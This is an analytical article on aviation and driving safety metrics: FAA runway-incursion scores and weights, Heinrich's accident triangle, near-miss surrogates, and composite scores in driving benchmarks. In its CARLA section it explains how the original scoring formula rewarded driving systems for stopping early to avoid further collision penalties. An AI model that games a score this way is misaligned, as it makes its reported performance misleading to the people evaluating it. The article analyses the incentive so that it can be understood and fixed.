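The FAA removed the section of the route from its charts in March 2025. It has since published a review of helicopter routes around the country that left out Washington. In January 2026 it told the NTSB informally that it had studied Washington separately, but the board had not received that study when it completed its report. In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, the FAA asks Congress for money to address the findings, including weak oversight of its own air traffic arm.

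The public database will need a distance threshold, which will strongly affect how many events it records. In the Washington records, a limit of 500 feet would have produced about one event every five days, while the FAA's existing limit of one nautical mile and 400 feet produced 13 a day. The tighter limit would identify the most alarming passes but leave small airports with too few events to analyze. The wider one would reveal busy crossing points sooner but also include many encounters that were never dangerous. Publishing counts at several distances would avoid having to choose a single limit.

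## Do frequent minor events predict rare severe ones?

The close calls that aviation agencies count are surrogate events, meaning frequent, less harmful events that an evaluator uses to estimate the risk of rare severe ones. Whether surrogates work decides whether an event rate can stand in for a tail measure, because the rate of severe events is a product:

$$\lambda_{\text{severe}} = \lambda \times q,$$

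where $\lambda$ is the rate of all events and $q$ is the share that turn out to be severe. If $q$ is the same for every system, ranking by $\lambda$ and ranking by severe events give the same order. The evaluator also needs much less data. If one near miss in 200 ends in an injury, the same mileage yields 200 times as many near misses as injuries.

If $q$ differs between systems, the system with fewer minor events can have more severe ones. Suppose one delivery robot brushes against 40 pedestrians per 1,000 deliveries and knocks over one in 200 of them, while another brushes against 20 and knocks over one in 50. The second robot has half the contact rate but knocks people over twice as often. Waymo's milder severity mix is a real example of a different $q$, so its injury-crash rate understates its advantage in serious crashes.

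### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that $q$ is roughly fixed goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents at work, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that cutting minor accidents would cut severe ones in proportion.

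The evidence for these figures is weak. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for the original research. Even Heinrich's later co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich described the 330 accidents as having the same cause in the first edition, as similar in the second, and as similar and involving the same person in the third, but he never explained the changes. He did not mention a sample of more than 5,000 cases until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. At his ratio, over 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents without an injury, which companies rarely kept on file.

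A fixed ratio is also implausible for some hazards. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's figures, the worker would have a 10-in-11 chance of escaping unhurt.

The top level of Heinrich's triangle is "major" injuries, which many users also misread as deaths. Heinrich counted an injury as major if anyone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation office, which included almost anything that needed more than first aid. His ratio therefore does not relate minor accidents to deaths.

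*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reviews later studies, which found very different ratios. Bird used 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. Skiba estimated from West German records that there were 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratios differ partly because the studies define events differently, but they also depend on the type of work. Railway maintenance workers, for example, are more likely to have a near miss or a fatal accident than anything in between.

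### Shared causes without a constant ratio

Arguments about the triangle often confuse the claim that minor and severe accidents have the same causes with the claim that their numbers stay in a constant ratio. Wright points out that whether the ratio is constant doesn't show whether the causes are the same. A train driver may pass a red signal for the same reason at two places, but a collision is possible only where the track layout lets another train cross the path. The ratio of collisions to passed signals can therefore differ between the two places even though the cause is the same.

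The ratio of minor injuries to deaths can change for a whole workplace even if it stays constant for each hazard. Suppose a factory has one death per 1,000 minor lifting injuries and one per 10 minor electric shocks. Over a decade it records 1,000 lifting injuries, 20 shocks and three deaths. If it halves its lifting injuries over the next decade, its minor injuries fall by 49%, but its expected deaths fall only from 3 to 2.5, or 17%. US figures that Wright quotes from the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book show a similar difference between hazards. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused almost no temporary total disabilities but 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

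Some railway evidence supports the idea that minor and severe events share causes. Wright classified the causes of 240 incidents at one British rail company into 21 factors, such as training and procedures. Only three differed significantly in frequency between injuries, damage and near misses, though with so few incidents the study could easily have missed moderate differences. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later found matching patterns of causes in Dutch accidents and near misses involving trains that passed red signals.

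The evidence for a constant ratio is much weaker. The 1980 edition reports that the frequency of US work injuries fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Both fell, but the severe share of injuries rose by about 65% (0.33/0.20 = 1.65). Manuele cites insurance data from 1999 and 2003 in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

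In a more recent comparison, EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* contrasts a fall in the US rate of recordable injuries, from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016, with an eight-year high of 5,190 deaths in 2016. The contrast looks worse than it is, since the injury figure is a rate but the death figure is a count, which can rise simply because more people are working.

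Minor events can help predict severe ones even when the ratio between them isn't constant. The largest test of this, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), used data from more than 25,000 US mines between 2000 and 2012. It found that mines with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death the following year. More severe injuries were stronger predictors than mild ones, as the triangle would suggest, but this pattern depended on how injuries were classified. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that lesser incidents could predict deaths at a mine in a later year, with significant caveats. An inspector could reasonably use such records to decide which mines to visit first, but not to calculate how many deaths to expect.

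### 27,079 runway incursions

In a study published in November 2026, Kolomiiets asked whether the airports with the most runway incursions per takeoff or landing are also the ones where an incursion is most likely to be severe. His data cover 27,079 incursions and 920 million takeoffs and landings at 565 US airports with control towers between fiscal 2008 and 2024.

His first model estimates how often incursions happen. For airport $i$ in year $t$, the expected number $\mu_{it}$ is

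$$\log \mu_{it} = \log E_{it} + \alpha + u_i + \gamma_t + \mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}.$$

Here $E_{it}$ is the number of takeoffs and landings, which turns the count into a rate. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and $\gamma_t$ captures national changes from year to year. The terms in $\mathbf{x}_{it}$ describe the traffic, such as the share of private flying, and $u_i$ is the remaining effect specific to the airport. The yearly counts had a variance 8.6 times their mean, far more than independent events at a uniform rate would produce, so Kolomiiets used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variance. The model also pulls extreme rates at quiet airports toward the average, because one or two events can make such an airport look very unsafe.

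Rates differed widely between airports. An airport one standard deviation above average had 2.84 times the average rate. Exact ranks were still very uncertain, and the 90% interval for an airport's rank typically spanned 134 of the 565 places.

A second model predicts an incursion's severity class from the type of error, the type of operator, the year and the airport. It uses the 23,165 incursions with both a severity class and a known type of error. Kolomiiets then compared each airport's incursion rate with the airport's effect on severity in this model. The rank correlation was −0.08, with a 90% interval from −0.14 to −0.02. The table groups the 510 airports compared by whether they were above or below average on each measure. The last column shows how many airports would fall in each group if frequency and severity were unrelated, given the same totals.

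| Group | Airports | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Above average in frequency and severity | 155 | 162 |
| Above average in frequency only | 170 | 163 |
| Above average in severity only | 99 | 92 |
| Above average in neither | 86 | 93 |

Kolomiiets attributes the result to the types of traffic at different airports. The fifteen airports most clearly above the national median are all small fields with little airline traffic. Joplin, Missouri, leads with 186 incursions per million takeoffs and landings, compared with 29.4 nationally. Incursions at such fields come mainly from private pilots' mistakes, which tend to be mild. The odds of a more severe class are about nine times as high for controller errors, which are more common at large hubs. This explains well why the overall severity mix differs between airports. It is less convincing for the −0.08, because the severity model had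 already adjusted for the type of error and operator.

### Does a correlation of −0.08 make incursion rates useless?

Kolomiiets goes further than his result supports when he concludes that the incursion rate is almost useless for predicting where a catastrophe is likely. He correlates the incursion rate, $\lambda$, with the fraction of incursions that are severe, $q$, but the rate of severe events is the product of the two. If $q$ is unrelated to $\lambda$, an airport with three times as many incursions per landing will, on average, have about three times as many severe ones.

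By the study's own estimates, $\lambda$ varies much more than $q$. The standard deviation between airports is 1.05 for the logarithm of the incursion rate and 0.40 for the log-odds that an incursion is in class A or B. If the two vary independently, the correlation between the logarithms of an airport's incursion rate and its severe-incursion rate is about

$$\frac{1.05}{\sqrt{1.05^2 + 0.40^2}} \approx 0.93.$$

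If the severity figure were 0.61, the upper end of its interval, the correlation would still be about 0.86. This rough calculation ignores differences in the types of error at each airport, which would lower the correlation. But it shows that incursions can be a good surrogate for severe incursions even when the correlation between frequency and severity is near zero.

A better objection to ranking airports by incursion rate is that the severity classes describe how close an incursion came to a collision, not how many people the collision would have killed. A near collision between two training aircraft at Joplin can be in the same class as one between two full airliners in Chicago.

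The evidence on the most severe classes is also limited. Only 233 of the 23,165 incursions were in class A or B, fewer than one for every two airports in 17 years. The −0.08 therefore mostly reflects whether an airport's incursions fall in class C or class D. Results for the two ends of the scale can differ. For example, a US airline's involvement raised the odds of a more severe class by 29% over the whole scale but lowered the odds of class A or B by 37%.

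The method may also pull the correlation between frequency and severity toward zero. Kolomiiets modeled the two separately instead of using the joint model he had planned. When an airport has few incursions, its estimated severity comes mostly from the model's default assumptions, which don't depend on how often incursions happen there.

The choice of denominator had a larger effect on which airports appeared to have high incursion rates. At the smallest class of airport, doubling traffic raised expected incursions by only about 60%, so a rate per landing makes busy airports look safer than an adjustment that accounts for this would. The model flagged 199 airports as very probably above the median rate. When Kolomiiets excluded local flights, mostly practice circuits, from the denominator, 66 airports joined or left that list.

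Kolomiiets is the study's only author and runs FlightFinder, the data platform that supplied the incursion records. He states that no revenue depends on the findings. The records originally come from the FAA, and he has published the data and code, so others can check the work.

### Airlines with more incidents did not have more deaths

An older comparison of airlines seems to provide stronger evidence against surrogates. Barnett and Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared major US airlines' rates of nonfatal events with their passengers' risk of death from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, so airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. Barnett and Wang conclude that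 nonfatal events do not help to measure an airline's current safety.

Barnett and Wang's own analysis of deaths makes this conclusion doubtful. The largest US airlines had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang found that chance could explain the differences between them. If the airlines were equally safe, no surrogate could predict which of them would have more deaths. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.63 to be distinguishable from chance.

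Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Fuller reporting may explain part of the rise. A regulator relying on the reported rate would have thought flying was becoming more dangerous.

### Near misses on the road

Traffic researchers have long counted conflicts, in which road users come close to colliding. Many use time to collision, the measure behind the Leeds crash predictions. A car 15 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. According to Wright, van der Horst found in 1991 that this value separates normal from critical driving well. He did not compare the conflicts with crash records, so the result helps define a near miss but doesn't show that near misses predict crashes.

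Brown made that comparison in the same year. Wright reports that observers recorded 665 conflicts in three days at a location with 378 crashes over the previous five years, or roughly 1,000 conflicts for each crash. But 142 of the crashes, more than a third, involved left turns, and the observers saw very few left-turn conflicts. Anyone who relied on the conflict count would have overlooked those crashes. Three days may have been too short to include the conditions in which left turns go wrong. Drivers who turn into a car they haven't seen may also tend to crash without many near misses beforehand. Wright objects that Brown compared frequencies and not causes, but an evaluator who wants to replace a crash rate with a conflict rate needs this comparison.

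Time to collision is particularly weak at intersections. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, explain that the simplest version treats each vehicle as a point moving at constant velocity. If two cars cross the same spot half a second apart, the points never meet and the time to collision is infinite, even though the cars may have missed each other by a metre. Modelling the vehicles' real size, or predicting several possible paths for each, reduces the problem. Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several metrics at urban intersections, and they expect time to collision alone to miss some dangerous situations even on highways.

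Hard braking is easier to record than time to collision, but it measures the response to a danger rather than the danger. A driverless car that often brakes sharply for objects that aren't there will have a high hard-braking rate but may rarely hit anything. One that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit the person without braking at all. Human drivers make both kinds of mistake, but in different proportions, so a link between braking and crashes among human drivers may not hold for driverless cars. Westhofen and colleagues also urge care with the older conflict metrics, which researchers designed to study human behavior.

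The Leeds predictions agreed with police records, which is more encouraging, though the test was not demanding. Outsiders cannot easily run a similar test on driverless cars in the US, because the federal reporting order does not cover near misses.

### When luck decides the severity class

A runway incursion's severity class depends partly on luck. Werfelman (2016), in *Re-Evaluating*, describes a study of this problem by researchers from the FAA and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In their example, four aircraft lined up on a runway without clearance. The error was the same each time, but the incursions were classed as A, C or D. One of the class D cases was arguably the riskiest, because the pilot also started to take off without clearance.

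Only 1.2% of incursions in the researchers' data were in class A or B. They worry that safety managers overreact to these few and learn too little from the rest, which often begin with the same mistakes. They propose scoring each incursion by the collision risk it created:

1. Match the incursion to a standard scenario, using only what was known up to the moment it began.
2. Estimate how often that scenario occurs per takeoff or landing.
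3. Use a simulation to estimate the chance that it ends in a collision.
4. Estimate how much harm such a collision would do.
5. Combine these figures into a risk and compare it with a safety limit.

Suppose pilots line up on the runway without clearance five times per million takeoffs and landings at both a busy hub and a quiet airfield. A landing aircraft is dangerously close in 10% of these cases at the hub and 1% at the airfield, and 1 in 100 of these close encounters ends in a collision. The collision risk is then 5 per billion takeoffs and landings at the hub and 0.5 per billion at the airfield. Each unauthorized lineup at the hub gets ten times the score of one at the airfield, whether or not a landing aircraft was dangerously close at the time.

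In the airport data, luck explains only part of the difference between class A and class D events. The odds of ending in class A or B are nearly five times as high for controller errors as for pilot errors. A plain count of incursions would be an excellent surrogate if $q$ were the same everywhere, but $q$ depends on the type of error, so adding the two types together loses information. Counting each type separately would keep most of the benefit of large numbers without requiring a collision model.

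The modelled score also has problems. The researchers drew up 169 main scenarios and tested them on 232 past incursions. Nearly all the incursions fitted at least one scenario, but 31% fitted more than one, often because the reports did not explain what the pilot or driver had intended, and the choice of scenario could change the score. The simulation also needs realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots and controllers react. The effect of luck on the severity classes tends to average out over many incursions, but a wrong reaction time would distort the score of every incursion in a scenario, and collecting more reports would not correct the error. The researchers therefore want to keep recording how incursions end, to check the model against real outcomes.

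## What happens when severity is weighted into a single score?

A severity weight sets how many minor events count as much as one severe event. By giving every kind of event a weight, an evaluator can combine thousands of incidents into one score and set a limit for it. Some dangers may hardly affect the score, depending on the weights and the rule for combining the parts.

### The FAA's runway score

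Until 2019 the FAA judged runway safety mainly by severe incursions. Its target was fewer than 0.395 class A and B incursions per million takeoffs and landings, or about 20 a year, according to *Aviation Safety*, an audit by GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The FAA met the target every year from fiscal 2011 to 2018.

An incursion requires something on the runway that shouldn't be there, so the target left out excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. It would not have counted a September 2018 accident in Greenville, South Carolina, where a small aircraft slid off the side of a runway and went down a 50-foot cliff, killing two people. GAO also cites a finding that runway excursions made up about a third of US commercial accidents with deaths or a wrecked aircraft from 2006 to 2015.

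In October 2019 the FAA made a new Surface Safety Metric its primary measure, as the FAA's *Runway Safety* page explains. It covers collisions on runways and taxiways, excursions, incursions and other incidents on taxiways. The agency calculates one figure for commercial flights and another for all other flying:

$$\text{risk index} = \frac{\text{sum of event scores}}{\text{takeoffs and landings} \,/\, 1{,}000{,}000}.$$

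The FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2018-2020* justifies the change by arguing that the four incursion classes do not adequately measure the risk to people and property. A class C or D event can be more dangerous than one in class A or B, as in the class D case where a pilot lined up on the runway and began to take off without clearance.

### 333 near collisions for one fatal accident

The FAA bases the weights on how close an event came to killing someone. GAO quotes several of these weights from an August 2017 FAA document. The last column is calculated from them by division.

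| Outcome | Weight | Events that equal one fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal injury | 1 | 1 |
| Serious injury | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Minor injury | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Class A incursion, nobody hurt | 0.003 | 333 |
| Class B incursion, nobody hurt | 0.002 | 500 |

The largest increase in weight is between nobody getting hurt and someone getting slightly hurt. A minor injury counts as much as 100 near collisions, but a death counts only 3.3 times as much as a minor injury.

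The low weight for near collisions is not absurd. If a weight stands for the chance that a similar event kills someone, 20 severe incursions a year would imply one fatal accident every 17 to 25 years. But it means that severe incursions, which used to be the whole target, hardly affect the index. If commercial flights had 0.395 of them per million takeoffs and landings, all in class A, they would add

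$$0.395 \times 0.003 \approx 0.0012$$

to an index whose limit is now 0.38. Severe incursions could become a hundred times as common and still use up only about a third of the limit.

AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports that severe incursions rose 44% in 2025 while the total fell about 1%, to just over 1,600. (Kolomiiets' lower total of 1,477 for fiscal 2025 may cover different months or miss late reports.) A rise from nine severe incursions to 13, for example, would be 44%. If the four additional incursions were all class A, they would raise the index by about 0.0002 over roughly 54 million takeoffs and landings. The FAA now publishes the index to two decimal places, so an increase that small would usually not show.

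Minor incursions could easily affect the index more than severe ones because there are so many of them. If each class C or D incursion had a hundredth of the weight of a class A incursion, 1,670 of them would add about 0.05 to the sum of event scores, compared with 0.027 for nine class A incursions. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation explains its commercial target almost entirely in terms of incursions and singles out classes A and B, so readers would expect a jump in near collisions to show up in the result.

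The FAA's score is also unusual in that it appears to depend on the kinds of injury and the shares of people affected, not on the number of deaths. According to the agency's *FY2023 Portfolio of Goals*, it adds up weights for an accident's injuries and aircraft damage, then subtracts a credit for the share of people who were less badly hurt or of aircraft that were less damaged. In a simplified version, where a fatal accident scores 1 minus the share of people who were less badly hurt, a crash that kills the lone pilot of a small cargo plane would score 1, and one that kills 30 of the 150 people on an airliner would score 0.2. The real calculation has more terms, so its figures would differ. IATA's fatality risk treats deaths in a similar way.

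### Limits that the results never approached

The FAA has met its limits in every year for which results are available.

| Fiscal year | Commercial result | Commercial limit | Non-commercial result | Non-commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.39 |

The commercial index rose by about 70% between 2020 and 2022 but stayed far below the limit, so the FAA still passed. The higher limits took effect in fiscal 2023. The FAA says it uses forecasts based on past results to set "challenging but reasonable" targets, but the new non-commercial limit was five times the latest result. That result more than doubled to 0.58 in 2024, which was still less than half the new limit but close to the old one. A change in the weights or the data might justify the increase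 in the limit, but the FAA's profile of the measure describes neither.

Revisions can change the index more than a real change in safety does. The commercial result for fiscal 2020 was about 0.03 in the FAA's first summary, 0.044 a year later in its methodology report, and 0.07 in the 2023 document. The non-commercial result rose from 0.222 to 0.41. The agency sensibly recalculates the index when reports arrive late, but anyone comparing a new result with an old one may be comparing a first count with a final one.

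The printed formula for non-commercial flying also divides by the number of commercial takeoffs and landings. This is probably a misprint, though it appears in both the 2021 and 2023 documents. If the FAA calculates the index that way, non-commercial flying would look more dangerous whenever airlines cut their schedules.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined the metric shortly before the FAA adopted it and found two faults in the data. One was that the FAA collected excursions from three sources, so the same event could appear more than once. Officials replied that duplicates would not affect the assessment of risk, because excursions known only from air traffic controllers' reports tend to be minor. Their reply is plausible under weights like those of 2017, but GAO objected that the FAA could not know whether it was true without finding the duplicates. The FAA's *National Runway Safety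 Plan 2021-2023* lists an improved process for removing duplicates as completed in September 2021, and GAO confirmed the fix in January 2022.

The metric also left out most accidents on the ramp, where crews load, fuel and service parked aircraft. The FAA's runway safety manager argued that aircraft move slowly there and deaths are rare. Pilots' union officials called ramps the "scariest part of airports", and the Flight Safety Foundation had estimated 27,000 ramp accidents and incidents a year worldwide. Leaving an event out of a score has the same effect as weighting it at zero, but the omission is harder to notice because no zero appears in the table of weights.

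GAO also noted that the weighted risk of runway events fell between fiscal 2011 and 2018 while reported incursions nearly doubled, from 954 to 1,804. The FAA plotted a similar comparison for 1997 to 2016 and concluded that cumulative risk decreases because the agency sees and mitigates more incidents. The two trends do not establish this explanation, since controllers may have reported more minor events in years that happened to have fewer accidents. GAO thought that some of the rise in incursions might be real.

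The FAA still needed other numbers after adopting a single score. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the transportation department's inspector general recommended that the FAA finish an integrated safety dashboard and set procedures for using safety data in decisions. The FAA agreed. By then the Surface Safety Metric had been its primary runway measure for more than five years, and the FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026* keeps it.

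The FAA had tried a broader index before. Defense Daily's *Single Index Proposed to Measure Safety of Aviation System* describes a 2004–2008 plan to track the risk of death and injury to everyone exposed to civil aviation, using an index similar to the Dow Jones share index. The plan built on the work of Arnold Barnett, co-author of the airline comparison in the previous section. The FAA's *Portfolio of Goals Fiscal Year 2004* (2004) lists a "Composite Index" as one of nine safety goals, alongside separate goals for airline accidents, private flying and runway incursions. The department's goals for fiscal 2026 don't include such an index.

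### A driving score that rewarded stopping

Benchmarks for driving software also combine safety with getting somewhere. Researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard, to compare systems on set routes. The original driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty factor $p_j$ for each infraction of type $j$:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

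where $n_j$ is the number of such infractions. The factors are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

A car that completes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives 60% of the route without an infraction and then stops scores 60. The second car's higher score is reasonable if it stopped to avoid a crash. But a car that drives badly can also score higher by stopping early, because each new collision removes 40% of its score so far.

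Version 2.1 of the leaderboard replaced the product with a sum in the denominator:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

The coefficients $c_j$ are 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The two versions give nearly the same score for a single infraction but differ when infractions accumulate. Suppose a car hits another vehicle at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% marks of its route and incurs no other penalties.

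| Where the car stops | Vehicles hit | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the 20% mark | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Just before the 40% mark | 1 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Just before the 60% mark | 2 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Just before the 80% mark | 3 | 17.3 | 25.8 |
| At the end of the route | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

This car gets its best score under the original formula by stopping before its second collision, which nearly doubles its score, whereas the revised formula scores it highest if it finishes the route. The revision helps researchers compare weak systems on long routes, where the product in the original formula shrank almost to zero. However, it also rewards driving on through repeated collisions, even though a real car with this record should stop.

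Neither version completely removes the incentive to stop early. A car that stops after driving 90% of the route without an infraction scores 90, while one that runs a stop sign and finishes the route scores 80. Later versions of the leaderboard also penalize driving too slowly and getting stuck in a traffic situation, which makes stopping less attractive.

In both versions, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, more than a car that drives 45% of the route perfectly and stops. In the revised formula, hitting one pedestrian carries the same penalty as running four stop signs or two and a half red lights, however fast the car was going. These weights vary far less with severity than the FAA's. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a simulated collision need not be fatal and running a stop sign need not be a near miss, but a driving score still shouldn't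 be read as an estimate of harm.

### Hard conditions and soft averages

NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned paths a few seconds long against recordings of real traffic, treats some failures as disqualifying. Its extended score for one scene is

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times W \times L \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2K + 2H + 2E}{16}.$$

The four factors in front of the fraction are the hard conditions, which are causing no collision ($N$), staying on the drivable area ($D$), driving in the right direction ($W$) and obeying traffic lights ($L$). Each is normally 1 or 0, but a few milder failures get half credit. The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision ($T$), progress ($P$), lane keeping ($K$) and two measures of comfort ($H$ and $E$). A failure is not penalized if the human driver in the recording committed it too.

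A path that causes a crash with another car therefore scores 0, however smooth it is. A path that comes dangerously close to a crash loses only the $T$ term, so it scores 11/16, or 0.69, if everything else is perfect. A path that stays safe but makes no progress also scores 0.69, so the designers in effect judged a near miss and a lack of progress equally bad.

The hard conditions protect the score only within a scene. Researchers report the average over many scenes, and that average lets good scenes make up for crashes. Suppose planner F causes a crash in 2% of scenes and scores 0.95 in the rest, while planner G causes one in 0.5% and scores 0.92 in the rest:

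$$0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931, \qquad 0.995 \times 0.92 = 0.915.$$

F ranks higher despite having four times as many crashes, because it gains slightly more progress or comfort in every other scene. Small gains on many routes can also outweigh additional crashes in CARLA's average over routes.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

The rule for combining components can change a ranking even if everyone agrees on the components. For example, three invented vision systems for cars are each scored on two components. The first measures how well a system detects the objects it might hit, and the second measures how quickly it detects them. Both scores range from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect).

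| System | Detection | Speed | Average | Product | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | **0.28** | 0.40 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.50** |

Each rule picks a different winner. P finds every relevant object but usually too late to brake, and it still has the best average.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, the 2025 paper from the first section, uses a weighted sum of this kind to combine collision relevance and perception time. If one component is perfect and the other is 0, the total equals the perfect component's weight. Totals up to 0.2 get the label "high risk of fatality", so the label applies in this case only if that weight is 0.2 or less, and at most one of the two weights can be that small. With equal weights, a car that detects everything far too late would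 score 0.5 and avoid the label, as would a car that instantly detects only irrelevant objects.

Perception researchers have also used a power mean, which covers the range between these rules with one adjustable exponent $k$:

$$M_k = \left(\frac{a^k + b^k}{2}\right)^{1/k}.$$

At $k = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. As $k$ approaches 0, it ranks systems as the product does, and as $k$ becomes very negative, it approaches the worst component. Q wins at $k = -1$, with 0.51 against 0.50 for R and 0.33 for P, and R wins at $k = -2$. An exponent above 1 is worse for safety because it lets high scores offset low ones more. P's lead over R grows from 0.10 at $k = 1$ to 0.22 at $k = 2$. If high numbers mean danger, a large positive exponent instead emphasizes the worst component. The exponent is as much a judgment about severity as the weights are, though its practical meaning is harder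 to explain.

Multiplying component scores lowers the total as more components are included, even when each score is good, so ten components at 0.95 give only 0.60. A zero in any component also makes the whole score zero. In NAVSIM, a path that hits a car scores the same as one that hits a car, leaves the road and runs a red light, so a developer who fixes two of the three faults sees no improvement in the score.

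A worst-component score also hides improvements. If R's detection rose from 0.5 to 1.0, its score would stay at 0.5. SafeVLA-Bench's severity index similarly records only the worst moment of a run, so the rest of the run doesn't affect it. Taking the worst component also depends on a shared scale, because it treats 0.4 for detection as worse than 0.5 for speed even if the two numbers aren't comparable.

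Averaging is the wrong choice for the vision systems because a car must detect a pedestrian and do so in time, and excelling at one does not make up for failing at the other. Adding suits the FAA's events better, since the total harm from two separate accidents is roughly the sum of the harm from each.

### What explicit weights make possible

An unweighted count of events still implies a choice of weights. The FAA's old target in effect gave every class A or B incursion a weight of 1 and everything else, including the two deaths in Greenville, a weight of 0. A weight of 0.003 for a near collision is debatable, but an auditor can challenge it because it is stated. Readers of a panel of metrics also weigh the numbers against each other, usually without saying how.

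This advantage lasts only while the weights are published. The FAA now derives them from a Bayesian network, a statistical model trained to estimate how close each outcome is to a fatal one. The agency's profile of the measure describes the model but does not list the weights, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation of 333 near collisions for the current index.

A single score also lets an agency set a single target, so the agency can't claim success by pointing to whichever number improved. It can still raise the limit, as the FAA did, but the change is easy to see.

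The FAA credits its metric with revealing the growing danger of aircraft lining up with or using the wrong runway or a taxiway. In response, it added an alert that warns controllers when an arriving aircraft is heading for a taxiway. The FAA says the alert is now in place at 43 airports. The metric's wider range of events probably contributed as much as its weights, because a list of all runway events by type could have revealed the same trend.

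The strongest practical case for a single score is on leaderboards. When dozens of research teams submit driving systems, different systems will often win on different metrics, and a single score ranks them. Developers will then work to raise the score, including by having their systems stop early if that raises it. Because CARLA's formula was public, anyone could work out that stopping early raised the score, and the organizers could change the formula.

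## Under what conditions can one number replace a panel?

A single score can replace a panel in a particular decision if both would lead to the same choice. Four situations guarantee this, at least for part of the panel: one system is better at every level of harm, all systems have the same severity mix, the decision-maker cares only about expected harm, or the score is so far inside its limit that the tail must be within its limit too. In each case the evaluator also needs enough data to trust the score, and the guarantee may no longer hold once developers start to optimize the score.

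### One system is better at every level of cost

Suppose system 1 is no more likely than system 2 to exceed any given run cost:

$$P[C_1 > x] \le P[C_2 > x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Stochastic dominance holds when system 1 is no more likely than system 2 to exceed any given run cost. System 1 is then at least as safe under every metric that depends only on the distribution of run costs and never falls when costs rise.

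To see why, we can sort each system's runs from worst to best and pair them by rank, so that the worst 1% of one system's runs are matched with the worst 1% of the other's. Dominance means $\mathrm{VaR}_u(C_1) \le \mathrm{VaR}_u(C_2)$ at every level $u$, so in each pair the cost of system 1's run is no higher than the cost of system 2's. A metric that never falls when costs rise therefore cannot rate system 1 as more dangerous on these pairs. Pairing does not change either system's cost distribution, so if the metric depends only on that distribution, the same result holds for the original runs. The proof needs only two of the axioms Majumdar and Pavone propose, monotonicity and law invariance.

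The mean, the maximum, VaR and CVaR at every level, and the share of runs over any limit all qualify. According to *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020), so do almost all risk measures in practical use. Mean-plus-variance does not, because it can penalize a system for its good runs. The proof also doesn't cover event rates, which depend on more than run costs.

Of the metrics that qualify, the mean is the best single score because two robots have the same mean only when their distributions are identical. They can have the same VaR even when their worst runs are very different.

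Systems A and B from the earlier table don't meet this condition. A has a cost of 10 in 20% of runs and B has a cost of 150 in 1%, so neither dominates the other. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to avoid harmful answers, points out that dominance leaves such pairs unranked. It measures how far a pair is from dominance by adding up the gaps between matched outcomes. In the worst 1% of runs, B's cost is 140 higher than A's, which adds 1.4 to B's average. In the next 19%, A's cost is 10 higher than B's, which adds 1.9 to A's average. The difference of 0.5 is the gap between their means, so comparing means shows only the net result.

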